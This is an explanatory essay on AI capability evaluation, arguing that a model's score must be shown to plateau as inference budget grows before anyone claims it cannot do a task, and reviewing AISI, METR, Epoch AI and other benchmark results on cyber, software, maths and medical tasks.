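# Showing that an AI model's score has stopped rising with inference budget before claiming it cannot do a task

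## What a low score under a limited budget shows

Evaluators measure what an AI model can do by giving it a set of tasks and calculating the share it solves. A high score is evidence that the model has an ability. People often treat a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability, which can easily lead to an inability claim, a statement that a model cannot do a task or a class of tasks. Such claims matter most when the task is dangerous. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to basing their safety measures on tests of specific capabilities. A developer who believes that its model cannot break into a computer network may therefore release it with fewer protections.

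Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but failing under a limited budget shows only that the model did not solve it before the test stopped. Since every test stops at some point, anyone who claims that a model cannot do a task has to show that a larger inference budget would not have changed the score.

### What a model spends during a test

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model that answers an exam question may first write out pages of working, and these reasoning tokens can far outnumber the tokens in the answer. A model that works as an agent uses even more. It writes a command (a tool call), software runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and decides what to do next. Each round is called a turn. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, enforces limits and records its score. A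 run is one attempt at one task, ending when the model stops or is stopped, and an evaluator may give a model several runs at the same task. The inference budget is how much the model may use on a task in total, measured in tokens, turns, attempts, hours or dollars.

Each turn uses more tokens than it adds to the record of the run, because the model rereads the whole record every turn and the total token count includes that text each time. Suppose the model writes 500 tokens per turn and its tools return 1,500. After 100 turns the record is 200,000 tokens long, but the run has used about 10 million tokens in total.

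Papers count tokens differently, so a budget of "5 million tokens" is hard to interpret without knowing the counting rule. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the method above and includes text that the provider keeps in a cache between turns. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights cached input at a tenth of fresh input and output at double fresh input, which would put the run above at roughly 1.2 million tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) counts only the reasoning and answer tokens, which total 50,000 in that run.

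The largest budget that a test allows is its cap. Caps keep tests affordable and comparable, since giving two models different budgets means giving them different tests. The cost comes mostly from the number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paid about $10 on average for a cyber run with a cap of 50 million total tokens, according to its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. At that price, a hundred tasks with five runs each would cost about $5,000 per model.

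Evaluators set very different caps. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give 16,000 tokens as the usual allowance for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 1 million for the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath. *When Agents Slow Down* sets a target of 100 million tokens per session. Other evaluators limit time instead. *TML-Bench* (2026), for example, gives an agent 4, 10 or 20 minutes to build a predictive model from a table of data.

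### The score as a curve

An evaluator can run the same test under several caps and plot the score against the budget. The result is a score-versus-budget curve. Its horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. Here is an invented example, in which two models face the same 100 tasks:

| Cap on total tokens per run | Tasks solved by model A | Tasks solved by model B |
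|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 million | 20 | 14 |
| 10 million | 30 | 14 |

Someone who tested only at 100,000 tokens would report 10% for both models and might conclude that neither can do any of the other 90 tasks. A test at 1 million tokens would already show that this is wrong for model A. Its score is still rising by ten tasks per tenfold increase in budget when the test ends, with no sign that the rise is about to stop. Model B gained nothing from the last tenfold increase.

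Model A's 30% is therefore a lower bound on its ability. A model that can solve a task within 1 million tokens can also solve it with a limit of 10 million, because it doesn't have to use the rest. Raising the cap can add solved tasks but, apart from chance, cannot remove any. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a larger budget would give a higher score. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post that covers several fields besides cyber security, draws the same conclusion.

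The argument assumes that the evaluator credits a correct answer that appears anywhere in the run. McFadyen and colleagues also tried crediting only the first or only the last answer a model submitted, and scores were lower on most of their benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a correct answer and then made it worse. When only the last answer counts, the score can therefore fall as the run gets longer. The highest score on the curve is still a lower bound on what the model can reach.

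A claim that a model cannot do a task requires at least a plateau in the curve of its score against inference budget. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where more budget raises the score by less than a small amount stated in advance. Model B appears to have reached one, but two points with the same score are weak evidence, and a curve can be flat for reasons unrelated to the model.

Scores do plateau, so the requirement can be met. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance stopped improving past some number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined. AISI found that every model's score on HealthBench levelled off within the usual budget.

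### Why a run fails

A score counts every unsolved task the same, but the failed runs behind it can differ a great deal.

The simplest explanation for a low score is that the model cannot do the task. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, classified the causes of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. Some runs failed because of a wrong calculation or inference at a crucial step (6 for GPT-4, 7 for o1), and others because of an unworkable plan or the wrong choice of tool (4 for GPT-4, 6 for o1). In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, and more tokens would probably have led to more repetitions.

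Alternatively, the cap may have ended the run while the model was still working. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If a patient is alive when a medical study closes, the researchers know that the patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer the patient will live. Likewise, a censored run shows that the model needed more than the cap to finish, but not whether it would have succeeded. Scoring rules usually discard this information. *Timely Machine* (2026) counts a response that exceeds its time budget as incorrect. *TML-Bench* counts a run that exceeds its time limit by more than a small grace period as a timeout, even if the agent has already produced a file with its predictions.

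A limited budget is appropriate when speed is part of the question, and *TML-Bench* treats working quickly and improving a result over time as separate abilities. But a score of zero under such a budget doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to do the task. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phone apps, Agent-S2 achieved the highest performance without a token limit but scored 0% under a standard one, so the zero was a result of the limit.

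Censoring also affects long tasks most. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer tend to need more tokens, as AISI found for cyber and software tasks, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. Claims that a model cannot do a task are often about these long tasks.

The remaining explanation is that the harness or the protocol (the rules of the test) kept the model from using its budget. McFadyen and colleagues list turn limits, timeouts and poor context management among the causes. If the harness in the invented example of 2,000 tokens per turn also stopped every run after 30 turns, the model would use fewer than 1 million total tokens, whatever the token cap. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million would change nothing, and the resulting false plateau would look just like model B's curve.

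Limited memory can have the same effect. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at one time, and a long run breaks down when the window is full unless the record can be shortened. In the invented run, 100 turns would fill a window of 200,000 tokens, the smallest among the models in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment.

A turn limit also censors the run, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one. In practice, the two differ in their remedy, because a larger token budget helps a run that ran out of tokens but not one stopped by a different limit.

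Models that give up early are harder to classify. In the METR sample, o1 abandoned the task partway in 16 of its 32 failures and GPT-4 did so in 8 of its 31, submitting an answer that was nonsensical or that the model had not checked. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by Joel Becker (joelbkr), who co-wrote the METR paper, describes a benchmark on which agents have ten hours to train a language model further. Several recent agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

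One can fairly blame the model for stopping early, since knowing that a job is unfinished is part of being able to do it. But whether giving up is final depends on the protocol. In *When Agents Slow Down*, the evaluators resume the session of any agent that exits before reaching its target. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in a run and prompt it after each one to refine the answer or try another approach. An evaluator who does nothing similar has learned that the model does not finish such tasks when left alone, but not whether it could finish them.

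### Why evaluators long neglected the budget

Neglecting the effect of inference budget did little harm for some time. AISI wrote in its March 2026 post with the security company Irregular that, until recently, extra budget rarely changed results. Many models plateaued quickly because they lost track of what they had done, could not recover from failures and planned badly over long stretches. The failures in the METR sample fit this account. GPT-4 repeated failing actions in 12 of 31 failed runs, and o1 did so in 2 of 32. A model that repeats failing actions less often can make better use of additional turns.

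The 2025 paper introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of model ability, quotes the paper's claim that models had "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate". That may well have been true of the models tested, but it does not carry over to their successors. A team that keeps an old token limit for a new model is assuming a plateau that nobody has observed. METR also raises a more basic problem, which is that a score "at the plateau" is not well defined if the success rate never stops rising as the token limit increases.

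The assumption began to fail, at least for cyber tasks, with models released from November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field typically allowed. They cautioned that they had tested only cyber tasks and could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness rather than the model. They also pointed to METR results suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering.

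McFadyen and colleagues observed in June 2026 that many evaluations still use modest token budgets, allow one submission and report a single score.

### What an inability claim is relative to

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* makes the dependence on test conditions explicit. The quantity it measures is

$$A(\mathcal{M}, \pi; D, I, E, H, B),$$

the expected success rate of a model $\mathcal{M}$ under a protocol $\pi$, given the distribution of tasks $D$, the information $I$ that the model can see, the environment $E$ it works in, the harness $H$ and the budget $B$. A measured score estimates this quantity for one configuration, "rather than an intrinsic property of the model". An inability claim rests on such scores, so it is relative to the same things: a set of tasks, a protocol (with its harness and tools) and a range of budgets.

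In the invented example, the evidence shows that model B solved 14 of these 100 tasks in this harness with one run per task, and that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million total tokens added none. It does not show that model B cannot do the other 86. A harness that summarises old turns, or five runs per task instead of one, might change the number solved. There is no evidence about budgets above 10 million tokens.

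## What happened when evaluators raised the budget

Since late 2025, several teams have tested models with far larger inference budgets than evaluators normally allow. Scores rose by more than ten percentage points on some benchmarks and barely changed on others.

### Five public benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five public benchmarks. The benchmarks were HealthBench, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many academic fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects).

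Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of those runs it received oracle feedback, meaning the harness reported whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other five, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The harness also used compaction, replacing the earlier part of a long run with a summary so the run could continue past the context window.

The team compared the score at its own budget cap with the score at a budget typical of published evaluations. Where published budgets varied, it used the largest as the baseline.

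| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (total tokens) | Cap in the study | Increase in budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
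| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The ± figures show the spread across models. On the first two benchmarks, the spread is nearly as large as the gain, so some models must have gained far more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving at larger budgets.

The FrontierMath average warrants some caution because it comes from only 12 tasks. With ten runs per task, the 11.7-point gain is about 14 extra successes in 120 runs, and one or two tasks could account for most of them. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training, which could raise their scores but would not obviously explain why they needed millions of tokens to reach the answer.

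On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they did not. The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with many submissions could have solved by elimination.

The small gains at the bottom of the table come from very different increases in budget. HealthBench is the most convincing flat result, since a 625-fold increase barely raised the score. Even there, McFadyen and colleagues don't conclude that the models had reached their limit. The language model that graded the answers may have been unable to distinguish good answers from better ones, or the harness may have been poorly suited to the task.

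On TerminalBench, the token budget rose only 1.4-fold, and all six models were still improving at the cap by more than the study's threshold for a plateau. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also high. Published TerminalBench evaluations limit time rather than tokens, and models used roughly 7.3 million tokens within the longest limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median limit is 15 minutes. An evaluator who keeps to the usual limits may therefore miss much more than 1.3 points. When AISI compared 1 million tokens with 10 million, it reported a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks but did not specify whether this was a relative increase or percentage points.

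Similarly, the starting point of 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to 250 turns, but some published evaluations stop after 50 turns, or about half a million tokens. Increasing the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens raised the score only slightly, but that doesn't show that the smaller budgets in common use are large enough.

### What newer models do with a large budget

McFadyen and colleagues then looked at individual tasks to find out where the newer models were better. They added 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, which ten models had attempted with a cap of 50 million tokens. A task counted as within a model's reach if at least two of its runs solved it. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

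$$R = a + bG + cE + dGE + \text{error}.$$

Here $R$ is 1 if a task is within a model's reach and 0 otherwise. $G$ is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart. $E$ is how easy the task is, measured by the median success rate of the other models. The coefficient $b$ estimates how much more likely the newest model is than the oldest to reach a task of average difficulty, and a negative $d$ means the improvement is larger on harder tasks.

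Similar equations estimated reliability (how often a model solves tasks it is capable of solving) and efficiency (how many output tokens it needs to solve one). The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, calculated from the coefficients.

| Benchmark | Tasks within reach (points) | Success rate on those tasks (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
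| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| AISI cyber tasks | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not, and on every benchmark except HealthBench they also solved tasks more reliably. They often used fewer tokens too, though this improvement was less consistent. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the cyber tasks, the newly solved tasks were mostly harder ones. This is partly unavoidable, because older models had already solved the easy tasks.

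These estimates compare models at large budgets, so they don't show how much the budget itself contributed. To examine that, the study measured how steeply each model's score rose once the model had begun to solve tasks. Newer models had clearly steeper curves on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but the relationship was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks. AISI's general claim that newer models gain more from extra tokens therefore has good support on about half the benchmarks. AISI notes in a footnote that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

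### Cyber tasks at 50 and 100 million tokens

The cyber tasks are self-contained puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. In the March 2026 experiment, AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens on a subset of its private tasks, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Both found that models released in November 2025 made better use of the larger budget than models released earlier.

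In AISI's tests, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of the tasks, which would be about six in a suite of 71, were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI considered its sample large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

In the analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models were still improving on the cyber tasks at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI later reported higher scores for the latest models at budgets above 100 million tokens.

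A larger budget also lengthens the estimated time horizon. AISI tracks this horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, normally with a cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. When AISI raised the cap to 50 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

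An evaluator has good reason to doubt that factor of seven. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more, so an estimate of 14 hours extends the fitted curve past the longest task. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six long tasks in every run with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not improve its score on them. AISI also wrote in that post that horizons become impossible to calculate without the small cap, because the models succeed too often. Its later estimate uses a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps the curve from taking extreme values when nearly every run succeeds.

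The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026 it had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with the 2.5-million-token cap. A trend 60% steeper would double the horizon about every 2.9 months.

AISI uses even larger budgets for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Linus Folkerts and colleagues reported the first results in March 2026, with budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

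No model AISI tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million, which is more than most benchmarks allow, might have concluded that no model could complete it.

Partial scores were also still rising at the end for three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high score short of the maximum. AISI nevertheless expects budgets above 100 million tokens to raise scores further, especially for recent models. There was only one task, with five runs per model, so a single good run can change a curve considerably, and it is unclear whether Mythos Preview had really reached a plateau.

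In AISI's later count, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs. No model, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview, had done that before. A claim that a model cannot do a task can become outdated when the developer updates the model, even if the name stays the same.

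### METR's contrary result

METR found much less benefit from large budgets in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR allowed 32 million tokens per run, the most it had used in any evaluation. This was largely because the interface to the model had no setting for generating several candidate replies to one request, so METR's harness used more tokens for each action.

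The model generally used its tokens productively, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million per run. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It plotted time horizon against token count for this and other models and concluded that higher budgets were unlikely to help them.

Some of the curves in that plot turn upwards just before the end. METR traced this rise to the harness, which reminded models to submit their solutions when they were close to running out of tokens. Since METR counted unfinished runs as failures, a model with a working solution scored nothing until it submitted. The reminder would presumably have produced a similar rise at a smaller budget, so the rise is little evidence of what a larger budget would add. It also suggests that some of the flat stretch beforehand came from finished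 work that the models had not submitted.

To check whether a different harness would do better, METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness and a simple one with automatic compaction. Both seemed to perform worse than its usual harness, and the estimated horizon with Codex was below an hour. But METR could not run all three on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time improving the compaction harness than its usual one. The comparison makes it less likely that the usual harness was limiting the model's performance, but a better harness could still exist.

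Some failures came from faulty tasks rather than from the budget or the model. METR identified seven broken or ambiguous tasks, and leaving them out raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 28 minutes. More tokens cannot help with a task that has no fair solution, so a few such tasks can lower the score at which a curve levels off.

METR's result doesn't directly contradict AISI's. The token counts are hard to compare because METR's harness used extra tokens per action, and METR warns against comparing absolute numbers between models. The tasks also differed. METR mainly tested software engineering, where McFadyen and colleagues also found little gain on SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens. But in their study, scores on TerminalBench were still rising at 10 million, so it would be wrong to conclude that software tasks never need more than 5 million.

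### Tasks that take days or weeks

Most software benchmarks contain tasks that a person could finish in hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, worked with METR on *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of much longer tasks. It tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without seeing the source code. The model can run the original program, read its documentation and compare outputs. The model's version must produce exactly the same output on every test, including tests the model has never seen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that a human engineer would need weeks to months to rebuild the hardest of the 25 programs without AI.

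Epoch AI allowed 1 billion tokens per run on most programs and more on the largest ones. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates an engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same job. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, although it counts as a failure under the benchmark's rules.

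These results show that some models can work productively for far longer than most evaluations allow. They don't show how much the last few hundred million tokens added, because they are final scores at one large budget. Memorisation may also have helped, since the models had probably seen the original open-source programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that it explains most of the performance, because models succeeded on some programs that its memorisation check didn't flag and failed on some that it did.

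The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives overall success rates of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No model rebuilt any of the largest programs, even with the large budgets, which is better evidence of a limit than most failures provide. But models that failed to rebuild a program typically passed at least 90% of its tests, and a run that close to finishing might succeed with more time.

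For the public leaderboard, Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days per run, so it would have cut off a 19-day run after the first week. A slow model could reach the time limit with most of its tokens unused.

Joel Becker's blog post describes an earlier case in which METR researchers expected a plateau and did not find one. Their benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine learning research tasks that seemed far too hard for the models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores rose as the researchers collected more runs per task. The curve appeared to level off slightly between 12 and 20 runs, but this flattening disappeared with more data.

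The RE-Bench curve plots scores against the number of runs. Scores within a single run usually leveled off over time, so an evaluator who only extended each run would have missed the continued growth that came from adding runs.

Becker's post also discusses PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers. When OpenAI published it in April 2025, the best models' scores levelled off after a few hours. Human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Becker expects that models from April 2026 could use a much larger budget. The results above make this plausible, but it is still a prediction.

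### Attacking and defending

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured the budget in dollars and compared offensive with defensive security tasks. The offensive benchmark, Cybench, has 39 hacking puzzles. In the defensive one, BOTS v1, a model searches security records to answer 31 questions about past attacks. Each model attempted every task three times.

The results for the lower cap of $0.80 come from replaying the finished runs, not from running the models again. A run counted as failed if it had cost more than $0.80. Most runs had an original cap of $2.10.

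| Model | Offensive score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain (95% interval) | Defensive score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% to 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% to 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
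| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% to 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% to 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra budget helps with offensive tasks and much less with defensive ones. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash fit that conclusion, but GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on offence. The replay can't show whether extra budget helps DeepSeek V4 Pro on offence, because it raised the cap only from $0.75 to $0.80, which was too little to change anything.

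High scores at low budgets explain part of the pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the defensive points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 also had little room to improve on the offensive tasks. Memory complicates the defensive scores too, because BOTS v1 is old and public, and a model that remembers an answer doesn't need a larger budget to find it. Given the questions but not the records, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%.

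The clearest evidence that scores on defensive tasks stay flat as the budget rises comes from new runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Doubling its spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, and the interval for the difference ran from −4.9 to 6.9 points. But a separate limit of 250 messages stopped 14 of the 93 runs at the higher cap, so the extra money could not help in those runs.

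Refusals produced even lower scores. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 offensive runs and scored 0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the evaluators' account, although other conditions may also have changed between the two tests. Neither low score measures what the model could do, and raising the budget would not have helped.

### Whether the model can check its own work

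According to AISI, some curves rise and others stay flat because more budget helps most when a model can check its own work. A model that can run its code or test an attack can detect errors and use the remaining tokens to fix them. Without that feedback, it may use them to defend a mistake or change a correct answer.

Many of the results fit the idea that a larger budget helps more when models can test their work as they go. Scores rose on the cyber tasks and TerminalBench, where models could try things out, but stayed flat on HealthBench, where they could not. On RE-Bench, agents could see their score while they worked. Kassianik and colleagues offer a related explanation for the results on defensive tasks, which is that extra money often paid for more searches after the model had already missed the important evidence.

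McFadyen and colleagues came closest to testing this explanation when they compared feedback conditions, and their results match what it predicts. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools for checking answers, oracle feedback nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget. On FrontierMath, where models could already run code, feedback barely changed the gain (11.9 points with it and 11.4 without).

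Models did not always gain much from a larger budget, even when they could check their work. The HealthBench harness gave models the exact score for each answer, but the larger budget added only 0.5 points. On SWE-Bench Pro and METR's software tasks, models can run code, but they gained little from the largest budgets. They may have already made most of the useful checks within the first few million tokens, but that would need testing.

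AISI lists where more compute helps, and why, as an open question. McFadyen and colleagues call the role of self-checking and similar opportunities "one plausible interpretation". None of these studies gave models the same tasks with and without a way to check their work. MirrorCode would suit this comparison because Epoch AI gives models a tool that runs the visible tests while they program. Evaluators could remove that tool and see whether scores stop rising at a smaller budget.

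## Deciding how large the largest budget must be

On several of these benchmarks, scores were still rising when the runs reached their cap. Evaluators cannot extend every test until scores stop rising, so they have to choose a cap in advance. The right cap depends on what they want to claim.

### Matching the cap to the claim

The weakest claim of inability is that a model cannot do a task at the usual cost. This is enough for a company deciding whether to use the model for a job, and the largest budget only has to cover what the company would pay. The price of having a person do the work is a sensible upper limit. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), by Erol and colleagues, uses the same comparison, assigning each problem to the cheapest available model, or to a human expert if the expert costs less.

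Safety decisions usually need the stronger claim that no actor of concern, such as a criminal group or a hostile state, could get the model to do the task. The largest budget tested must then match what such an actor could spend, which may be far more than any ordinary customer would.

An evaluator who cannot afford such a cap can claim only that the model failed at every budget they could afford. That claim means little without the amount spent. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one evaluators abandoned after $2. It recommends that evaluators report what they spent before stopping, including the cost of tools and human help.

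### A multiple of the usual budget

The simplest way to set a cap is to multiply the budget that published evaluations use. McFadyen and colleagues describe their caps as one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults, adjusted for task complexity. Scaling up from published budgets keeps results comparable with earlier ones and exposes budgets that are much too small.

Sometimes the budget only needs to be doubled. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), some agents used up their token budget before writing anything. The researchers raised the enforced limit from 115,000 to 230,000 output tokens but left the old figure in the instructions. On the two affected tasks, the agents succeeded in 1 of 8 runs before the change and 4 of 4 after it.

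The weakness of setting the cap at a multiple of the usual budget is that the usual budget may have little to do with what the task requires. FrontierMath's original harness allowed 100,000 tokens, and later evaluations allowed 1 million. A tenfold cap would therefore have been 1 million tokens at first and 10 million later, and scores rose considerably between those two budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, a far larger multiple barely raised scores.

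Multiples are also unreliable when budgets are measured in different units. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam as total tokens in one place and output tokens in another. The difference between the two counts is small for a model that answers without tools but very large for an agent.

MIRI found that the largest budget a model can put to use has grown over time, so a multiple of the usual budget that was generous for last year's models may be too small for this year's. Such a multiple is a reasonable first guess, but it is not enough by itself to justify claiming that a model cannot do a task.

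### The length of the task for a person

AISI offers a way to estimate what a task requires. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, it took the fewest tokens that any tested model had needed to solve the task and compared them with the time a skilled person would need. The two roughly follow a power law,

$$T = a\,h^{b},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $h$ is the human time and $a$ is a constant. AISI gives the exponent $b$ as roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If $b$ is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If $b$ is 0.7, it needs five times as many.

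AISI also gives examples, but they don't fit that exponent. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A 40-hour week is only 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even with an exponent of 1, a billion tokens for the week would mean more than 400,000 for the minute, rather than thousands. If each step in the examples multiplies the tokens by a thousand, the exponent is between 1.7 and 1.9. AISI describes this work as forthcoming, and until it publishes the details, both the exponent and the examples are rough guides.

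Holmes and Schmitt (2026) measured a similar relation in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, using 3,840 attempts at 50 mathematical programming problems. They divided all the tokens a model generated on a problem, including those from failed attempts, by its number of correct answers. For human time, they used the five fastest recorded solutions. The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations, and between 0.47 and 0.81 for four of the strongest models.

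*Think Fast* (2026) found a steeper relation when it compared models' time horizons with equivalent horizons measured in reasoning tokens. A tenfold longer time horizon corresponded to about 15 times as many tokens.

| Source | What it counts | Exponent | Tokens needed for a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holmes and Schmitt, four strong models | Generated tokens per correct answer | 0.47 to 0.81 | 3 to 6.5 times |
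| AISI, fitted | Fewest tokens in any successful run | 0.7 to 1.0 | 5 to 10 times |
| *Think Fast* | Reasoning tokens | about 1.2 | 15 times |
| AISI, implied by its examples | Not specified | 1.7 to 1.9 | 50 to 75 times |

Some of the disagreement may come from how tokens are counted. An agent rereads the earlier text on each turn, so its total tokens grow with the square of the number of turns, while the tokens it generates grow only in proportion to the number of turns. An exponent measured in generated tokens would therefore be too low for setting a cap on total tokens.

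The relation can still help an evaluator reject a cap that is far too small. The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, took at least 30 million tokens. Extrapolating from that figure, a similar attack that would take a person 200 hours would need at least 150 million tokens with an exponent of 0.7, 300 million with an exponent of 1 and 450 million with the *Think Fast* slope. A failure at 50 million tokens would then be almost no evidence about whether the model could carry out the longer attack.

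However, a cap above the estimate may still be too small. AISI's figures are the fewest tokens that any successful run used, and most runs need more. The plot also omits tasks that no model solved, which are the hardest ones and the ones that inability claims are about.

The Project Euler data suggest that this omission matters. Holmes and Schmitt's main fit left out problems that a model solved in fewer than half of its attempts. For GPT-5.4, the exponent was 0.51 when they included only problems with a success rate of at least 75%, and 0.75 when they lowered that threshold to 25%. The budget needed seems to rise faster near the limit of what a model can do. AISI cautions that tasks vary a lot around the trend, that it has tested only two fields, and that the minimum may change as models improve.

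### What an attacker could spend

If the claim is about an actor of concern, the most direct way to set the largest budget is by how much that actor could spend. Irregular recommends basing the cutoff on the relevant attackers' resources. It has in mind groups with limited money that attack many systems, need only occasional success, and could afford to spend $100 or even $1,000 on an operation.

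Noam Brown said in *RL for LLMs* (2026), a lecture at Stanford, that safety evaluations typically run on budgets below $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference. As a researcher at OpenAI, Brown has some knowledge of how developers test, but the slides give no source for either figure.

His two figures differ by a factor of 100,000. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) uses the same factor as an example of how far someone might scale up a model for a small number of important tasks. A company serving millions of customers could not do that for every request, but someone who wants help with one weapon could concentrate all their compute on a few questions.

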